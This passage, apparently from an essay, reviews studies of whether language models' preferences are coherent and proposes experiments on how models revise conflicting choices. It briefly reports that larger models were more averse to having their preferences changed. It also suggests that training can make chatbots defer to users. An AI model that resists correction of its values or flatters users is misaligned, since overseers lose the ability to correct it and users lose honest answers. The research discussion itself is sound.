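Cases where a model has no firm preference are harder to interpret. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that "always A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. They average the results from the two orders, which counts "always A" as a 50–50 choice and makes the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models.

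However, the answers would look the same if GPT-4o's preferences were incomplete, like those of the man who can't rank law against music. If it were indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should make it take the money in both orders. If it kept answering "A" in both orders from, say, $2,500 to $4,000, that would suggest incomplete preferences. The sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and both would be recorded as 50–50.

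### One ordering or several?

The fitted utility function treats a model's inconsistent answers as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model may instead switch between several rankings, each internally consistent.

Suppose a model picks one of three rankings with equal probability each time it compares two drinks: tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; or juice, tea, coffee. It will choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each two times out of three. Its more frequent answers form the tea drinker's cycle, although every ranking it uses is transitive. Majority voting can produce a cycle in the same way, even when no voter's own preferences are cyclic.

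Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks, with 50 items in each. The models judged which of two cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The researchers checked whether the choices met a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this condition by more than noise in a single ranking would explain, even when the researchers compared only answers to questions with the same wording and order of options.

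They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases it predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the driverless car, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

This is evidence against a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues allowed the noise to differ between items. Suppose a language model always chooses $1,000 over $900, but the value it places on a holiday varies. It might choose the holiday over $1,000 60% of the time and over $900 65% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to always choose the holiday over $900, yet these choices fit a single ranking of the holiday, then $1,000, then $900. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a statistical model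 that allows unequal noise, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from items that language models value less consistently.

Unequal noise can't explain all the results, because it never makes a cycle the most likely pattern. One of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings can produce this pattern.

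The additional rankings may not represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one it used most. Denver is the nineteenth largest city in the United States, so the model was confused about it. The number of rankings is also uncertain. Five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ranking for jokes, even though using a mixture of rankings hardly improved the predictions. In simulations, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

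### Other ways to be inconsistent

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When one investment had a higher return and less risk than the other, all of the models favoured it. When two choices implied a third, 11 of the models made the implied choice at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

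When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one letter. This supports the idea that a model can express indifference by always choosing the same letter. It loses nothing by doing so, since it ends up with the same investment either way.

The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Buchanan and Foster use a stricter version than the one in the fish, steak and soup example. They add a third investment that is worse than both others and check whether the odds of picking one of the original two over the other stay the same. Suppose a model picks A four times as often as B, but only twice as often once C is added. It still picks A more often, so its preference has not reversed as the diner's did, but it breaks the stricter rule because the odds have halved.

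If the odds change by a factor of f, the model scores 2/(1 + f), so halving or doubling them gives 0.67. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A model would score 0.12 if its odds changed about fifteenfold every time. But the score partly reflects how decisive a model is. If a model picks A a million times as often as B, a fifteenfold change in the odds would not visibly change its choices. Decisiveness may explain part of the gap between the two models' scores, because Gemma 4's odds responded most strongly to differences between investments and Llama 3.1 8B's responded least.

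Conflicts are more common when a model has to express its preferences as amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person and asked what flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that person. For one question, the models had to estimate the most the person would pay for an item. For another, they were given two items with prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

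For example, a model might estimate that a woman would pay up to $260 for a room that costs $200, and up to $330 for a room that costs $250. The first room would leave her $60 better off and the second $80, so the second could cost $20 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model instead estimates that the second room would have to cost $15 less for her to prefer it, its estimates are inconsistent about which room she prefers.

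Ford and colleagues made 48 comparisons of this kind for each model, asking each question 15 times. The first two columns below show how often the two methods gave amounts that differed by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers. The last column shows the typical error for hotels under the best-fitting set of values, as a share of the average price.

| Model | Amounts differed | Favoured opposite offers | Error for hotels |
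|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 45% |

Qwen appears most consistent in the first column but has the largest error in the last. Its answers may have varied so much between attempts that chance could explain many of the differences. For flights and apartments, every model's error was between 2% and 6%.

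These conflicts are between two kinds of dollar answer, whereas human preference reversals are between a price and a choice. The models were also estimating another person's preferences, not expressing their own. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. If the woman can't spend more than $300 on a room, she might name $300 as her limit for both a good room and an excellent one, yet still pay $60 extra for the excellent one when both cost much less. Ford and colleagues' test assumes that people have no such limit.

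A model's answers can also depend on how much it writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five small models using 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. They inferred which values a model favoured from the actions it chose in short answers, and compared these with the order of its arguments when it was asked to put the most important first. The two measures were only weakly related. Training models to be more helpful and better behaved modestly strengthened the relation. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, because the order of arguments is an indirect measure and another model judged which values each argument expressed.

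These results show that a model can be coherent in one respect and inconsistent in another. It might always rank three hotels in the same order, which would satisfy transitivity, and still give inconsistent dollar amounts. It might also always prefer the same one of two investments, but by a margin that changes when a third option is added. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in the largest models, while Chawla and colleagues tested mostly smaller models, using a condition that a model can violate without having any cycles. A claim that models are becoming coherent therefore needs to specify the rule and the type of question, as does a claim about people.

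### When a model sees the conflict

None of these experiments showed a model two of its own conflicting answers and asked whether it wanted to change one. Ford and colleagues left a model's earlier answers out of their prompts, and Buchanan and Foster used a separate session for every question, so the models had no chance to notice the conflicts the researchers measured.

Models that reason at length before answering provide some indirect evidence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that used more reasoning. If a model answers each question in a separate session, it can't notice a conflict between its answers however long it reasons, so fewer violations wouldn't be evidence of self-correction. The extra reasoning may just help the model calculate what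 each gamble is worth.

A forecasting system by Alur and colleagues, which Andrews also describes, comes closer. Several AI agents forecast the same event, and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts when they differ. The supervisor detects and resolves a conflict, but its task is to produce one number. Forecasts can also turn out right or wrong, so the supervisor can look for better evidence, but there is no similar evidence to look for when the conflict is about whether tea is better than juice.

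Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, and compared how much a model disliked each future with how strong its original preference was. Larger models were more averse to losing their strong preferences. If this attitude affected how models repair conflicts, we might expect them to give up the weakest preference in a cycle. But Mazeika and colleagues didn't ask the models to resolve a conflict in this experiment, and they caution that the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

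Suppose a researcher shows a model that it chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, and the model replies that it now prefers tea to juice. The model may have noticed the conflict and removed it, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

The model may have been deferring to the researcher. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, which can reward agreement. Asking whether an answer should change may also suggest that it should. The same demand effect complicates the human experiments, and it could be stronger in a system trained to satisfy its users.

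The answer may also have changed by chance. A model that chooses juice over tea 70% of the time will give different answers 42% of the time when asked twice, even if nobody mentions a conflict. If Chawla and colleagues are right, the model may have drawn a different ranking the second time, switching between preferences it already had.

Finally, the model may just be continuing the conversation in a plausible way. It bases each answer on the conversation so far, and people who have just seen a contradiction in their views often correct it. Experiments that adapt the dissonance paradigm for models face the same difficulty. If a model writes an essay in favour of a policy and then rates the policy in the same conversation, a more favourable rating could reflect the essay's presence in the conversation rather than a lasting change of attitude.

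Savage's new preference could last after he finished reading the ticket table because he remembered it. A conversation ordinarily doesn't change a language model. Buchanan and Foster point out that instructions in a prompt don't alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the researcher asks about tea and juice in a new session, using the original words, the probability of each answer is exactly what it was before.

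### A test of revision

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would first ask a model to compare pairs of items in many sessions, with varied wording and both orders of the options, to find sets of three for which it reliably chooses in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). They would then need to confirm each cycle with new answers. Many cycles picked from a small number of answers would be accidents that disappeared on the next attempt, and this would look like revision. Chen and Risen found a similar problem in the free-choice experiments.

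The researchers would then open new sessions under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model sees before it chooses again | What could change its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Its own three choices, which form a cycle | The conflict, deference or chance |
| Placebo | Its own three choices, which are consistent | Deference or chance |
| Another's conflict | The same cycle, described as another model's choices | The argument for consistency, or chance |
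| No reminder | Only the questions | Chance |

The conflict and placebo conditions would use the same wording. For example, researchers might list the choices and ask the model whether it would keep them all, change any, or say that it can't rank the items. They would not call the choices inconsistent or mention transitivity. Benjamin and colleagues used a placebo of this kind with students.

If a model changed 60% of its cyclic choices and 55% of its consistent ones, deference or chance would explain nearly all the changes. If it changed 60% of the cyclic choices but only 5% of the consistent ones, it would be responding to the conflict. It might do so because its training text contains many apologies for contradictions, but it would still be distinguishing contradictory answers from consistent ones. The condition with another model's choices would show whether it matters that the conflict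 is the model's own. If the model moved to the same consistent ranking in both cases, it would be applying a general rule about rankings, regardless of whose choices it saw.

The researchers should also test whether the revision lasts. After the model has changed a choice, they could present an argument for the original cycle, or ask in the same neutral words whether it wants to keep its new answers. If the model reverts as readily as it revised, it was probably following cues in the conversation. Humphrey and Kruse's human participants also switched in both directions, so this result alone wouldn't distinguish models from people.

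Testing whether the revision lasts takes more care, because a model with no memory between sessions will always return to its old probabilities in a fresh session, and researchers would learn nothing from that. They could instead let the model write a note for later sessions, without telling it what to write, and then test its preference between tea and juice indirectly, say by having it order drinks for a meeting on a fixed budget. For comparison, other sessions would start with a note of the same length, written by someone else, that gave a different consistent ranking. If the model followed both notes equally, that would show only that models follow notes. It would be more interesting if the model chose to record its repair, kept to it in new kinds of decision, and questioned a note that contradicted it.

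Language models may therefore be easier to test than Gilboa expected computer programs to be, because researchers can ask them whether they would change a choice. The answer isn't conclusive, though, since a model could express regret as fluently about a placebo conflict as about a real one.

### Training answers to agree

Developers can change a model permanently by training it, and they don't have to show it a conflict first. Andrews proposes generating many choice problems, checking the model's answers against the axioms, and penalising violations during training.

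For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sum a bookmaker could be sure of winning per dollar of prizes at stake. The man with the two rain tickets was certain to lose $2 on $20 of prizes, so his penalty would be 0.10. Training would push a model's probabilities for rain and a dry day towards a total of 100%.

Andrews stresses that such a penalty doesn't determine which beliefs or preferences a model ends up with. A similar test for spending looks for purchases that no utility function could explain. A model could pass it by always splitting its budget equally among the goods on offer, whatever they were, because someone whose utility was the product of the quantities would do the same. Training could therefore remove every measured violation by teaching the model a simple habit, and the model might lose its earlier preferences in the process.

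There is evidence that training can reduce inconsistency. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues reduced one kind of incoherence in models' predictions by training them directly on self-consistency. Chandak and colleagues trained models only to forecast events correctly, and the models' forecasts also became more consistent, because inconsistent forecasts can't all be accurate. That result gives no reason to expect the same for preferences.

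Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards a particular preference instead of towards consistency in general. They assumed that it valued an investment at

expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²),

where a higher β means a greater dislike of risk. Llama 3.1 8B started with a β of about 0.009. Consider a safe investment with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 14% and 30%.

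| β | Value of safe investment | Value of risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (before training) | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.0045 (one target) | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 (another target) | 8.0 | 13.9 |

The formula predicts that the model will favour the safe investment before training and the risky one after training towards either target. On problems that the models had not seen in training, their choices implied a β of 0.00456 for the first target and 0.000087 for the second, almost exactly the values they were trained towards. But the training did not make them more coherent in every respect. The score for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which was 0.92 before training, rose to 0.95 in the model that was nearly indifferent to risk and fell to 0.80 in the other.

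Whether this changed a preference or only some answers depends on how far the change extends. The trained models behaved as intended on new investments, so they had not just memorised answers. But every test used the same kind of question and a one-letter reply. If one of these models wrote a page of cautious financial advice, we would hesitate to say that it had come to like risk. Nair and Wang found weak correlations between short and long answers, which suggests that this could happen.

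Mazeika and colleagues used similar training to bring a model's political preferences closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that the change carried over to new scenarios. Their main test used held-out questions drawn from the same 373 outcomes, so the training had probably included most of those outcomes, paired with different alternatives. A stronger test would check whether the model acts on its new preferences when it isn't asked about them, such as when planning a budget or advising a voter.
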